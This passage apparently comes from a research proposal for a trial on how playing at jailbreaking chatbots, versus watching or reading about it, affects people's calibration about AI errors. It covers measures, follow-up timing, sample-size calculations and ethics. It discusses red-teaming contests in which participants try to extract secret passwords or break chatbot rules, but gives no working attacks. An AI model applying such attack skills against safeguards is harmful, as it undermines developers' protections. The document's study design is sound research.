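Participants would also accept or reject each answer, so that researchers could measure discrimination separately from general suspicion. This need not take long, since Li and Steyvers' participants typically finished the whole experiment, including 50 of these judgements, in about nine minutes. To encourage honest forecasts, researchers could copy the bonus in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, where a better Brier score gave participants a better chance of winning $4.

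To measure reliance, researchers could use Jones and colleagues' method, in which people answer a question, hear the AI's advice and then answer again. They would record how often people switch to right answers and how often they switch to wrong ones. To measure perceived ability to act, they could ask participants to rate how well they could protect themselves from a chatbot's mistakes. They should also let participants spend a little time checking a source, and record who does, to help detect fatalism.

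All participants should repeat the tests about six weeks later with new questions. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* cites a meta-analysis suggesting that resistance to misinformation weakens after about 13 days without a reminder. It also recommends testing whether people apply the lesson to other kinds of AI failure. Researchers should use stored answers from the original chatbots, because a company may update its model between tests.

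### How many participants

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.3² ≈ 175 people

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power, the 80% chance of detecting the difference. A difference of 0.3 is modest, since a random person from the better group would score better than a random person from the other about 58% of the time. Detecting a difference of 0.2 would take about 392 people per group, and detecting 0.5 would take about 63.

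Five groups of 175 make 875 people, which is enough for only one comparison. If researchers plan four comparisons and divide the 5% significance level equally among them, each group needs about 248 people. If a fifth of participants drop out before the follow-up, as in the opioid trial with patients, researchers must recruit about 310 per group, or 1,550 in total. Comparing each player with the matched watcher could take fewer people, because two people who saw the same session will probably give somewhat similar answers.

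This study is large for jailbreaking research, though smaller than some of the online experiments described above. Researchers who can't run a study this large could drop the group that plays and also receives the rates, and still test agency and compare playing with reading.

### Harmful output and attack skills

A demonstration can show that a chatbot's rules sometimes fail without producing anything hateful or dangerous. The target can be a secret password or a ban on mentioning pineapple on pizza. Offensive targets can distress participants, as they did in Kim and colleagues' study. But companies defend dangerous subjects more heavily, so the success rate for extracting a password will not apply to bioweapons. To cover dangerous subjects, organisers can quote specialists' tests rather than have the public repeat them.

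Watchers face an extra risk because they can't control what a stranger typed. Researchers should warn them, screen the recordings and let people stop without losing their payment. If researchers discard a recording, they must also exclude the player who made it from the comparison with watchers, so that both groups have seen the same failures.

Being fooled can also hurt people. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* describes a student whose AI-designed program failed during a live demonstration, which the student called "humiliating". The paper suggests that such feelings motivate people to learn, but that is a poor reason to provoke them in public when private feedback is available. If a trial requires deception, researchers can follow Jones and colleagues, who warned participants about the deception in the consent form and promised a full explanation afterwards.

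The proposed trial would also withhold the measured failure rates from three groups for six weeks, and some of those people may believe something false in the meantime. Researchers should tell participants at the start that they will receive more information later, and should send the rates and a debrief to everyone at the end, including those who dropped out.

Teaching people to attack chatbots could help a few of them do harm. A beginner who spends an hour trying to get a chatbot to reveal a made-up password probably adds little risk, but a large contest can produce thousands of new attacks, and organisers should report the serious ones to developers before publishing anything. Participants should attack only systems whose owners have agreed to it. Developers and security staff can use these skills at work, but if the trial found that readers became as well calibrated as players, there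 would be much less reason to teach attacks to everyone else.
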